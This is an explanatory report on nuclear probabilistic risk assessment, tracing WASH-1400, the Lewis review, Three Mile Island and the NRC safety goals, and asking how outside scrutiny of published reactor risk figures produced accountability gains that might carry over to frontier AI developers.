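# What publishing nuclear plant risk assessments did for accountability, and what could carry over to frontier AI developers

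## How a reactor's risk is calculated and who gets to see it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for working out which accidents a complex plant could suffer, how often each would happen, and what harm would follow. Outside the United States, engineers usually call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). It is best known for its use at nuclear power stations, where severe accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from the historical record alone. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and describes the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first comprehensive attempt to carry it out.

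Since then, regulators and reactor operators have published some of their results, and people outside the industry have used them to question how plants are run. This history is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they too must decide how much of their risk analysis to show outsiders.

### From a broken pipe to a core damage frequency

The analysts start with initiating events, which are disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe, a loss of power from the grid or a fire. For each one they draw an event tree, which maps the plant's possible responses as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reactor shuts down, whether the first cooling system works and, if it doesn't, whether the backup does. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends either with the plant safe and stable or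 with core damage. Core damage means the fuel is so badly damaged that the radioactive material coming out of it could seriously affect public health if it escaped the plant.

Each branch of the tree needs a probability, which usually comes from a fault tree. This works backwards from the failure of a system to the smaller faults that could cause it, such as a pump that won't start, a closed valve or an operator's mistake. Analysts multiply the probabilities of faults that must all happen for the system to fail, if those faults are independent. When any one fault is enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the numbers are small. The inputs come from operating records where they exist, and from expert judgement for very rare events. Analysts have separate methods for human error.

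The core damage frequency (CDF) is then a sum. In its explainer, NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, describes adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage:

CDF = sum over core damage sequences of (frequency of the initiating event × probability of each later failure or success on the path)

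For example, a small pipe break might drain cooling water from the reactor. High-pressure injection should replace the water. If it fails, the backup is to lower the pressure and pump water in with a second, low-pressure system. This example assumes that the reactor itself shuts down properly, and its numbers are invented. A break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each cooling system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

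| Path after the break (invented numbers) | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Safe |
| High-pressure injection fails, backup works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Safe |
| Both fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Core damage |

So this tree contributes one core damage accident in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that both cooling systems take their power from the same electrical panel, which fails one time in 1,000. The panel is ten times more reliable than either system, but its failure disables both. The chance of losing both systems rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the core damage frequency from this break rises from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Assuming that nothing connects the two systems would therefore understate the frequency by a factor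 of roughly ten.

*Tutorial on Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a training course for the NRC's technical staff, makes the same point with alarm clocks. An imaginary employee with one plug-in clock is late for work about eight days a year. A second clock reduces that to about five. More plug-in clocks would barely help, because a power cut stops them all, and with two clocks a power cut already accounts for nearly all the remaining chance that no alarm rings.

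Critics and defenders of PRA have disagreed about this step. Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, walked lay readers through a real pipe-break tree and told them that analysts multiply the probabilities along each path. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing group of outside technical experts, replied in a letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. It complained, among many other things, that he had not mentioned that the probabilities are conditional, meaning that each one depends on what has already gone wrong. In the shared-panel example, once high-pressure injection has failed, the backup's chance of failing rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10, because the panel may have caused the first failure.

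Real plants have many such trees. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors and found CDFs from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. This is an average rate, useful mainly for working out the chance of an accident over a shorter period, and does not mean that a plant will run for 20,000 years and then have an accident. Summed over all the country's reactors, these figures gave a chance of about 1 in 200 per year of core damage somewhere in the United States, if the plants did not change.

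### Release and harm

The calculations described so far make up a Level 1 PRA, which stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA starts from the core damage sequences and estimates what radioactive material would escape the containment, the structure around the reactor meant to hold it in. Its most-quoted result is the large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency per reactor-year of a large release before people nearby can be evacuated. For 55 American reactors, Siu and colleagues found LERFs between about 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a median roughly a fifteenth of the median CDF. A Level 3 PRA goes on to estimate injuries, later cancers and contaminated land, which depend on things the plant's engineers don't control, such as the wind, the rain and how many people live nearby.

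When Lochbaum wrote, most owners had submitted only Levels 1 and 2 to the NRC. He argued that these were not risk assessments, because risk includes consequences as well as probabilities. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards answered that many PRAs do calculate consequences, and that CDF and LERF are sensible stand-ins for most decisions about plant modifications because they reflect how the plant is designed and run. This seems right for engineering decisions, but someone who lives five miles away would learn little from CDF and LERF about what an accident would do to her town. The committee itself hoped that every plant would eventually have a Level 3 study.

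### Three kinds of uncertainty

Modern PRAs also try to establish how confident the analysts are in their answers, as NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* puts it. The current revision (2017) of NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) divides the analysts' lack of knowledge into three types.

Data uncertainty, which the manual calls parameter uncertainty, is uncertainty about the values of the inputs, such as whether the panel fails one time in 1,000 or one time in 300. Serious faults are rare, so there are few records of them, and those records can be ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear from a maintenance log whether a worn pump would have worked in an accident. Analysts therefore give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through to the final figure.

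Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something in the model. They may be unsure how the seals on a coolant pump behave once they lose cooling, or whether a given accident calls for one working pump or two. Analysts usually pick one assumption, then try others to see how much the result changes.

The hardest type is completeness uncertainty, which comes from whatever the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. A study may exclude earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, and analysts can at least put an upper bound on the risk from these. Other omissions go unnoticed, and no calculation inside the model will reveal them. Shutdown accidents show how large an omission can be. As Siu and colleagues describe, early studies concentrated on reactors at full power, until a French study found that the CDF during low-power and shutdown operation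 could, under some conditions, be comparable to the CDF at full power. The NRC then commissioned its own shutdown analyses of two American plants.

Published error ranges mostly cover the first type. In the older full-scope studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the upper end of the range (the 95th percentile) was typically at least ten times the lower end (the 5th), and the ranges generally left out doubts about the models themselves. The more recent estimates typically came with no numerical range. Readers should not rely on the later digits of a CDF quoted to two or three significant figures.

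### What an outsider can be shown

A company or regulator can publish a PRA in layers, which allow very different kinds of checking. The least detailed layer is the headline number, the CDF or LERF. An outsider can compare a plant's number with a numerical goal, with those of neighbouring plants, or with its own earlier figure, provided that the studies cover the same hazards. The outsider may be able to tell from the number that something is odd, but not what. In the invented example, nobody could tell from a published figure of 1 × 10⁻⁷ that the electrical panel had been forgotten.

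The dominant sequences come next. As the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out, a PRA may contain thousands of sequences, but relatively few account for most of the risk. An engineer can use a list of these to see where the analysts think the plant is weak. She can ask why a sequence she expected is missing, or why the owner hasn't fixed the one at the top.

Publishing the assumptions discloses more, including the failure rates, the number of pumps needed, the time allowed for operators to act, and the hazards left out. An outsider can check these inputs against maintenance and incident records, or against the plant's drawings, and find that the two cooling systems share a panel. For its own Level 3 study, the NRC (2022) published a whole volume on the site, the plant and the technical approach.

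The last item is the working model, with its documentation. Siu and colleagues list openness among the strengths of PRA, because a reviewer of a well-documented model can trace how inputs become outputs and identify alternative assumptions to test. Anyone can add the missing panel to a three-line tree with a pencil. In a model with thousands of sequences, an outsider who has only the list of assumptions can point out that the panel is missing but will struggle to say whether it matters. If the owner replies that it doesn't, someone who can run the model can settle the point.

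Access to one layer does not bring access to the next, and published layers become outdated. When Lochbaum wrote in 2000, the public could read the plant examinations that owners had sent to the NRC in the early 1990s. Owners had since prepared newer assessments to reflect changes to their plants, but few had submitted them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought Lochbaum's report was misleading, rejected most of his conclusions, and told the NRC that the examinations he had used were badly out of date. But it accepted that he had been "forced to rely on summary results" without the supporting PRAs, and it urged the NRC to make access easier.

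### What counts as an accountability gain

Publishing a risk result doesn't by itself make anyone answer for it, so this report counts an accountability gain only when an operator or regulator had to explain, recalculate or change something because outsiders used the result. It ranks these responses in that order because explaining usually burdens the organisation least and changing something burdens it most.

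Suppose a local group reads the assumptions behind the invented pipe-break tree and asks about the panel. The gain is of the first grade, "explained", if the operator publicly gives its reasons for treating the two cooling systems as independent. It is of the second grade, "recalculated", if the operator adds the panel to the model and issues the new figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The third grade, "changed", requires a change outside the calculation, such as a second power supply, a new procedure for operators, or a new rule from the regulator. A higher grade doesn't guarantee a safer plant, because the new power supply might matter less than something nobody asked about, and a good explanation may show that nothing needed fixing.

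An improvement that came after publication isn't enough to satisfy the word "because" in the definition. Estimated core damage frequencies in the United States have generally fallen since the plant examinations of the 1990s. Using results from that decade, Siu and colleagues put the combined frequency for a 100-reactor fleet at roughly 1 in 100 per year, twice their later figure. They attribute the fall partly to real changes at the plants and partly to better modelling, and both can happen without an outsider. Owners find weaknesses by reading their own PRAs, and accidents also force changes. For example, analysts developed detailed fire models after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

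One of Lochbaum's examples is hard to classify. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, a plant with the same basic design and owner. A recalculation cut the ratio to about two. Lochbaum's report can't have prompted the recalculation, because it already includes the new figure. Counting the episode as a gain would require a document linking the recalculation to an earlier question from an outsider. The committee's letter is much easier to classify. In it, the committee names the report it is answering and explains, among other things, why supposedly identical plants get different results, so the letter counts as a first-grade gain.

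Tracing of this kind will miss some real effects. An operator that expects critics to read its PRA may fix an embarrassing weakness before publishing, and no letter or ruling will record why. Documented gains are therefore better treated as a minimum. Tracing can also overcount, because an operator may cite a critic's question when announcing work it had already planned. The best evidence includes some sign of what the operator intended before anyone asked.

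## Outside review of the first published reactor risk studies

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits how much the industry must pay after an accident. An official estimate from 1957 had put an upper limit on the harm a large reactor accident could do, but nobody then thought the likelihood of one could be calculated. The new study was meant to estimate both. Stephen Hanauer, a commission official, was persuaded but uneasy, and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

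The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, in October 1975, nine months after the agency took over reactor regulation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the study with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. It took three years and cost $3 million.

### The study and its comparisons

Rasmussen's team drew event trees and fault trees for two reactors, one of each main American type, and extended the results to a fleet of 100. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought this estimate was accurate to within a factor of five.

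Few people read that far into a document nearly a foot thick. Most read the executive summary or news stories based on the NRC's press release. According to the release, part of which the NRC reproduced in a later statement, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

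In the executive summary, the team compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes, air travel and hurricanes, but counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. This left out later deaths from cancer, which could account for most of the harm from a release of radioactivity. The team had calculated those later deaths, and several reviewers of the 1974 draft had asked it at least to label the charts "early fatalities", but it never did.

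The NRC received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft from the Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society, industry groups and the Union of Concerned Scientists, among others. The team answered them in an appendix, mostly by grouping similar comments. One company's reviewer later judged that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his firm had found in the draft remained in the final version. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists published its own critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

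### How the Lewis group came about

The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was already reviewing the study, and its *Minutes of the ACRS Reactor Safety Study Working Group Meeting* (1977) record a session on it in January of that year. But it took pressure from Congress to produce an outside review. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly over the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and gave Udall's letters as the reason. A later NRC history puts more weight on the vigour of the critics' attacks. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, the pressure came from outside the agency.

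The seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. One was Frank von Hippel of Princeton, and another came from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. All were from outside the study, but Robert Budnitz joined the regulator, the NRC, as a deputy research director in August 1978, a month before the group reported.

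Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, firmly endorsed event trees and fault trees as sound methods. They wanted the NRC to use them more, especially to decide which safety problems deserved its inspectors and research money. Von Hippel added in a footnote that he doubted the methods could show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. Experience then amounted to about 300 reactor-years with the largest commercial reactors.

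The group would not say whether the study had overstated or understated the risk of reactors, because it had found errors in both directions. For example, the team had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which would make the risk look too low, but had given little credit to operators who improvise in an emergency, which would make it look too high. The group was certain only that the factor of five was too small. Lewis repeated this in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

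### An average that went wrong

The best-known of the group's technical objections concerned control rods, which operators or automatic systems insert to stop the chain reaction. The study team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. It took a single rod's chance of failure as 1 in 10,000 and worked out two extreme cases:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
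- If a shared fault disables all three in 1% of the cases where one fails, it is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

The team then took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The problem is the lower figure, which assumes independence, as did the pipe-break calculation that overlooked the shared panel. Under this procedure, an absurdly low lower bound pulls the answer down. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and that the procedure's critics were entirely right. They also criticized the NRC's staff for defending it for so long.

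By then, though, other NRC staff, in the Division of Systems Safety, had already published a better estimate, in April 1978, based on operating records. Inspectors at a German reactor had found that all the new relays in the shutdown circuit were defective because the manufacturer had not cured their plastic coating properly. One such failure in 659 reactor-years comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year. If each failure went unnoticed for two weeks, the shutdown system would be out of action about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, which makes the chance of failure on demand four to five times the study's figure. The staff recommended changes to all boiling water reactors and some pressurised ones to limit the damage if a reactor failed to shut down. The critics discredited the study's calculation, but it is hard to tell how far their criticism prompted the staff to produce a new one.

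### What the published inputs allowed

The group could make some of its other corrections only because the study team had printed its inputs. The team had assured readers that if radioactive strontium reached a small river through the groundwater, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues divided the study's release rate by its figure for the river's flow and got a concentration ten times the limit.

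The team had also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which predicted failure rates fell within a factor of four of the observed ones. The group noticed that these successes were for simple things such as meters and switches, where the failure rate depends on a single component whose rate is already known, so they were weak evidence that the method works for a reactor.

The team had also estimated that the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry had about a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. During the fire, the last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the time of failure as random, and so calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. In fact, they failed because the operators had used up the compressed air that ran them. The group compared the team's reasoning to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding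 that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. The group declined to offer a better probability, and said that the NRC should be learning from the fire instead of arguing over whether it was a near miss. The agency later began studying such events systematically in its Accident Sequence Precursor program.

These checks were easier than following a calculation through the study. Everyone who tried that found it hard, including the members of the group, who complained of being sent from the main report to one appendix and then another without reaching the answer. The group also pointed out that most people competent to review the study worked for the reactor industry, where they might feel inhibited, and that few other organisations had the resources to review it. The group wanted the NRC to keep the supporting documents for such studies and show them to responsible reviewers.

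The review group was not much kinder to the critics. It wrote that in debates about reactor safety, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". The study team had to find the good criticism among the rest, and some of the NRC's staff had developed what the group called a "siege mentality".

The group rejected one accusation, made by Daniel Ford, executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the study team had deliberately shut out unwelcome evidence. The Union had found internal memos in which a member of the team, E. Gilbert, described two ways to treat quality control in reactor construction. The team could collect only evidence that quality control was adequate, or it could look at the faults that government inspectors had found. Lewis and colleagues called the charge of dishonesty "without merit" because Gilbert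 had recommended the second approach, but they strongly disapproved of anyone having considered the first. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report.

His unease is understandable. The team had left out a whole section on quality control and said it wasn't relevant to the task it had been written for. Gilbert, however, told the group he thought the leaders had been right to omit it because opponents could have misused it, even though it was accurate and ought to reassure people. That is a reason for keeping facts from critics, and it is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation, though it doesn't prove that anyone falsified a result.

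### The NRC's reply in January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and stated that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. It also told its staff to:

- send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study, and in future to send out the study only with the Lewis report attached;
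- stop using the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision;
- keep its model of accident consequences out of licensing decisions about individual sites until someone had refined and tested it;
- find out how far past and pending licensing decisions had relied on the study.

This gain is of the third grade, "changed", because the NRC altered its rules for using risk estimates. The process is well documented from the first complaint to the final instruction. Udall's letters led to the group, whose findings led to the policy. The critics also deserve part of the credit, because the group took several of its objections from them, including doubts about the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

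The gain was limited because the statement required nothing of reactor owners, and the NRC disowned the old overall figure without calculating a new one. Four days later, Commissioner Gilinsky (1979) told his colleagues in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study* that interest from the press and Congress made it urgent to explain publicly the basis on which the NRC licensed reactors. He thought they should have done so long before.

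The utilities' research institute disputed that the direction of the error was unknown. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, it agreed with the group on most issues but argued that the study could have understated the risk by less than a factor of four, and had more likely overstated it. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had examined the study in more detail than the group.

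The study led to at least one physical repair, but outsiders had no part in it. While working on the pressurised water reactor, the analysts found that the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow only one way. By the time Lewis and colleagues reported, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

### Three Mile Island

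On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so cooling water drained away. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply, and much of the core melted.

In risk assessment terms, the Three Mile Island accident was a transient (a disturbance to normal running) followed by a small loss of coolant and made worse by human error. WASH-1400 had identified all three as important contributors to risk. Rasmussen's team had not studied a reactor of that design and did not predict the accident. But anyone setting priorities from the study would have spent more time on small leaks and operators' mistakes. Lewis and colleagues had told the NRC in September 1978 that neither its research nor its regulation adequately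 reflected those findings.

Six months was perhaps too short for the NRC to act on that reminder, but the study had been available to it for three and a half years. Robert Bernero, an NRC official whom Lochbaum quotes, said in 1983 that the nuclear community had become preoccupied with using risk analysis to show that reactors met safety goals. He said it had neglected the use of risk analysis for managing risk, which "had anticipated a TMI-type event".

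The critics had mostly missed this too. They argued over the total and the control rods, and the Lewis group was surprised that so few had commented on the study's treatment of human error, given how much depended on it. The group had no specialist in the subject, but it warned that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyse. Open publication let people find the errors they were looking for, but it did much less to make anyone act on the parts that were right.

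After the accident the NRC made more use of risk analysis, but in reply to a September 1982 letter from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, it maintained that its position was essentially the same as in January 1979. The committee later credited risk assessment with helping to bring about several safety requirements, including automatic starting of the backup water supply to the steam generators and, in part, the rules on reactors that fail to shut down and on plants that lose all alternating-current power. It did not try to separate the effect of the analysis from that of the accident, and it did not attribute any of these requirements to outside critics.

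### Indian Point and the five-plant study

The next dispute concerned particular plants. In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut down the Indian Point reactors, about 25 miles north of New York City. The owners of Indian Point, and of the Zion plant near Chicago, commissioned full risk assessments, and in 1982 and 1983 a licensing board heard evidence on the danger Indian Point posed. Opponents could now question the analysts under oath, which no reviewer of WASH-1400 had been able to do. In 1985 the NRC allowed the reactors to keep running. The petitioners had obtained explanations on the record, but not the shutdown they wanted. Opponents raised the plant's risk figures again decades later, when its owner applied to renew the licences.

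The NRC eventually replaced WASH-1400's disowned numbers with a study of five plants, known as NUREG-1150. It issued a draft in February 1987. Reviewers, including a panel the NRC had convened, objected particularly to how the analysts had used expert opinion where data were lacking, and the NRC had that work redone with a more formal procedure for questioning experts. It published a second draft in April 1989 and sent that out for review too before settling on a final version. The NRC explained that the study's quality and credibility were critically important because the study would play a significant part in carrying out its policy on severe accidents.

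This counts as "recalculated", and reviewers chosen by the regulator deserve most of the credit. Outsiders' influence was indirect, because their complaints about WASH-1400 had led the NRC to promise proper peer review in 1979. The replacement was also more open about uncertainty. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that it covered accident consequences in great detail and showed that they were very uncertain and varied greatly from site to site.

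## Safety goals as a public yardstick

A core damage frequency is hard to use without some idea of what frequency is acceptable. In the 1970s the NRC had no official answer. It licensed a reactor if it judged that the plant posed no undue risk to the public, without putting a figure on the remaining risk. Seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the agency set numerical safety goals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also wanted the NRC to explain how safe it thought reactors should be.

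The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the drafts that followed. The committee proposed trial goals in 1980. The NRC held two workshops with industry, academics and public interest groups, issued a draft for comment in 1982, and tested a revised version for two years from 1983. Its commissioners issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

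### Two goals and two objectives

The policy sets two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two quantitative objectives support these goals, and each allows a nuclear plant 0.1% of a risk that people already face:

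- Early death: for an average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- Cancer: for people living within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

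To turn the percentages into figures per person per year, multiply each background death rate by 0.001:

| Objective | Background risk per person per year | 0.1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early death | Accidents: about 5 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,000) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) |
| Cancer | Cancer: about 2 × 10⁻³ (1 in 500) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |

The industry's design guidance for advanced reactors uses the figures in the last column. In its replies to comments on its newest reactor rule, the NRC (2026) records one commenter's complaint that the basis for these figures was unclear. The early-death figure is easy to check against mortality statistics. Lochbaum cites 95,644 accidental deaths in the United States in 1997, when the population was about 268 million. That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per person, and the objective would be a thousandth of that, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The rounded figure in the table is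 therefore a little more lenient than the 1997 death rate would justify.

### Where the working values came from

Comparing a plant directly with these objectives takes a Level 3 PRA, which few plants have. The NRC therefore uses two working values instead, a CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and an LERF of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Neither value appears in the 1986 statement.

The CDF value did not originally come from the health objectives. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed 10⁻⁴ as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency was much lower, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were hard to analyse. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed the same figure in 1981 because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors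 it expected the country to have. The NRC included the figure in its 1982 and 1983 drafts but dropped it from the final policy. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

The LERF value replaced an earlier idea that failed. In the 1986 statement, the commissioners had asked the staff to examine a further guideline, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but nobody had defined "large". In 1989 the staff suggested that it should mean any release that could cause an early death outside the plant, which made the guideline very strict. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release kills one of them. If such releases happen once in a million years, the average person's risk is 10⁻⁹ per year, 500 times lower than the early-death objective allows.

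In 1990 the commissioners still believed that the guideline was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition of a large release would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives, and the commissioners let them stop working on a definition.

Two years later the Electric Power Research Institute published a guide that counted only large releases that come early. In 1997 the NRC's staff used existing PRAs to estimate how frequent such releases could be without exceeding the early-death objective, and arrived at 10⁻⁵. The relationship is simple:

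risk of early death = LERF × chance that a large early release kills an average person living within a mile

Since 5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 10⁻⁵ is 0.05, a plant at the working value meets the objective if that chance is at most 1 in 20. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in its 2000 letter that the value was consistent with the objective.

The same arithmetic links the CDF value to cancer. Dividing 2 × 10⁻⁶ by 10⁻⁴ gives 0.02, so a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer objective unless a typical core damage accident would give people within 10 miles more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. Most core damage accidents would probably do much less harm, because the containment would hold most of the radioactive material. A plant somewhat above the CDF value could therefore still meet both health objectives. The LERF value has a smaller margin because the staff chose it to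 protect the early-death objective "without undue conservatism". In the estimates that Siu and colleagues collected, the highest LERF was about three times its working value, and the highest CDF was roughly equal to the CDF working value.

### A standard with no penalty attached

Exceeding these values does not break the law. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper to the commissioners from the agency's senior staff official, says the policy "was not a regulation". The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC presumes that a plant provides this if it complies with the regulations. In 1990 the commissioners wrote that the safety goals were for generic use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". They thought PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

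The goals apply to the fleet as a whole. The advisory committee had proposed treating the NRC's rules as good enough if the plants licensed under them met the goals as a class. It wanted an average core melt frequency below 10⁻⁴ "for all but a few existing plants". The figures are also averages over time. Staff of the NRC (1998) pointed out that an annual average can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators have partly drained a reactor's cooling system during a shutdown.

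Outside critics no longer had to persuade anyone what frequency was acceptable, because the regulator had named one. They could ask an owner why its plant was above that value, or ask the NRC why it allowed this. But they could not use the value to force a repair. During the trial period, the NRC barred parties from litigating the goals in its hearings. Under the final policy, information developed from the goals could be one factor in a licensing decision, but never the only one.

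### Watts Bar against the yardstick

The Watts Bar estimate that Lochbaum criticised shows what happens when a published figure is too high. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, first calculated a CDF of 1 in 3,030 per year, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is more than three times the working value. (It is also about nine times the figure for Sequoyah, and not 13 times, as Lochbaum's summary has it.)

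The policy did not require the owner of a plant above the value to do anything. From the late 1990s, though, an owner who asked to change the plant's licence would have met some resistance, because the NRC expected these owners to propose only changes that did not raise the risk.

The NRC could have demanded more than the existing regulations required if it had found that the plant did not adequately protect the public, but a CDF above 10⁻⁴ does not by itself establish inadequate protection. Otherwise, to impose new requirements, the agency would have had to show under its backfit rule for existing plants that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost.

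The working value has some force here, because the staff treat a CDF reduction of at least 10⁻⁴ as clearly substantial. Repairs that lowered Watts Bar's CDF from 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ would have passed easily, and the argument would have moved on to their cost. But if a plant starts below 10⁻⁴, no repair can pass this test, because the plant's entire CDF is smaller than the required reduction. The staff can still argue for a smaller improvement, for example if the containment is likely to fail early in an accident, but they have to give more justification.

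None of this was necessary at Watts Bar, because the owner's recalculation put the CDF at 1 in 12,500 (8 × 10⁻⁵). Lochbaum cites a 1994 update of the plant's assessment for both figures, so the lower one was apparently available when the NRC licensed the plant in 1996. He accused the owner of adjusting the calculation until the result fell below the goal. He did not identify which inputs had changed, so readers cannot tell whether the owner had corrected pessimistic assumptions or chosen optimistic ones.

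His suspicion is reasonable, though he did not prove it. An owner whose result is over a published value has an obvious reason to re-examine its pessimistic assumptions, and an obvious point to stop once the result falls below that value. The new result was only 20% below the working value, while the uncertainty in a CDF commonly spans a factor of ten or more. That makes 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ practically the same result, but only the higher figure would prompt a question.

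### The arguments of 1986

The NRC's staff wanted to leave the health objectives out of the policy as separate numerical statements. The advisory committee objected in March 1986, and the commissioners kept them. If the staff had won, outsiders would have had little more than the phrase "no significant additional risk" to argue from.

The committee also worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions. The final statement omitted the draft's guideline for such analysis, which valued each person-rem (a unit of a population's total radiation dose) avoided at $1,000. Only some members wanted nuclear power to be safer than competing technologies, but the commissioners kept the weaker goal of a risk "comparable to or less than" that of those technologies.

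The commissioners gave a less satisfactory answer to the committee's complaint that it had found no adequate guidance on how to allow for uncertainty in a decision. They told the staff to use mean estimates and pay attention to the range around them, but did not specify how wide a range would make the mean too unreliable to use.

Two of the commissioners, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, supported the statement but attached additional views. In place of the core melt figure, the commissioners had promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant. That promise is hard to reconcile with the working value they later adopted for core damage frequency (CDF). If 100 reactors each had a CDF of exactly 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance of at least one core damage accident would be about 1% per year, or about one in three over 40 years.

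### Total harm and contaminated land

A more basic criticism is that both objectives measure the risk to an individual. The advisory committee noted in 1985 that even the cancer objective does not depend on how many people are at risk. Suppose two plants each exactly meet the cancer objective, but 1,000 people live within 10 miles of the first and 250,000 live within 10 miles of the second. The expected toll is 0.002 deaths per year near the first and 0.5 near the second, yet the two plants score the same. The committee's 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths and extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once, but the commissioners adopted neither as a quantitative objective.

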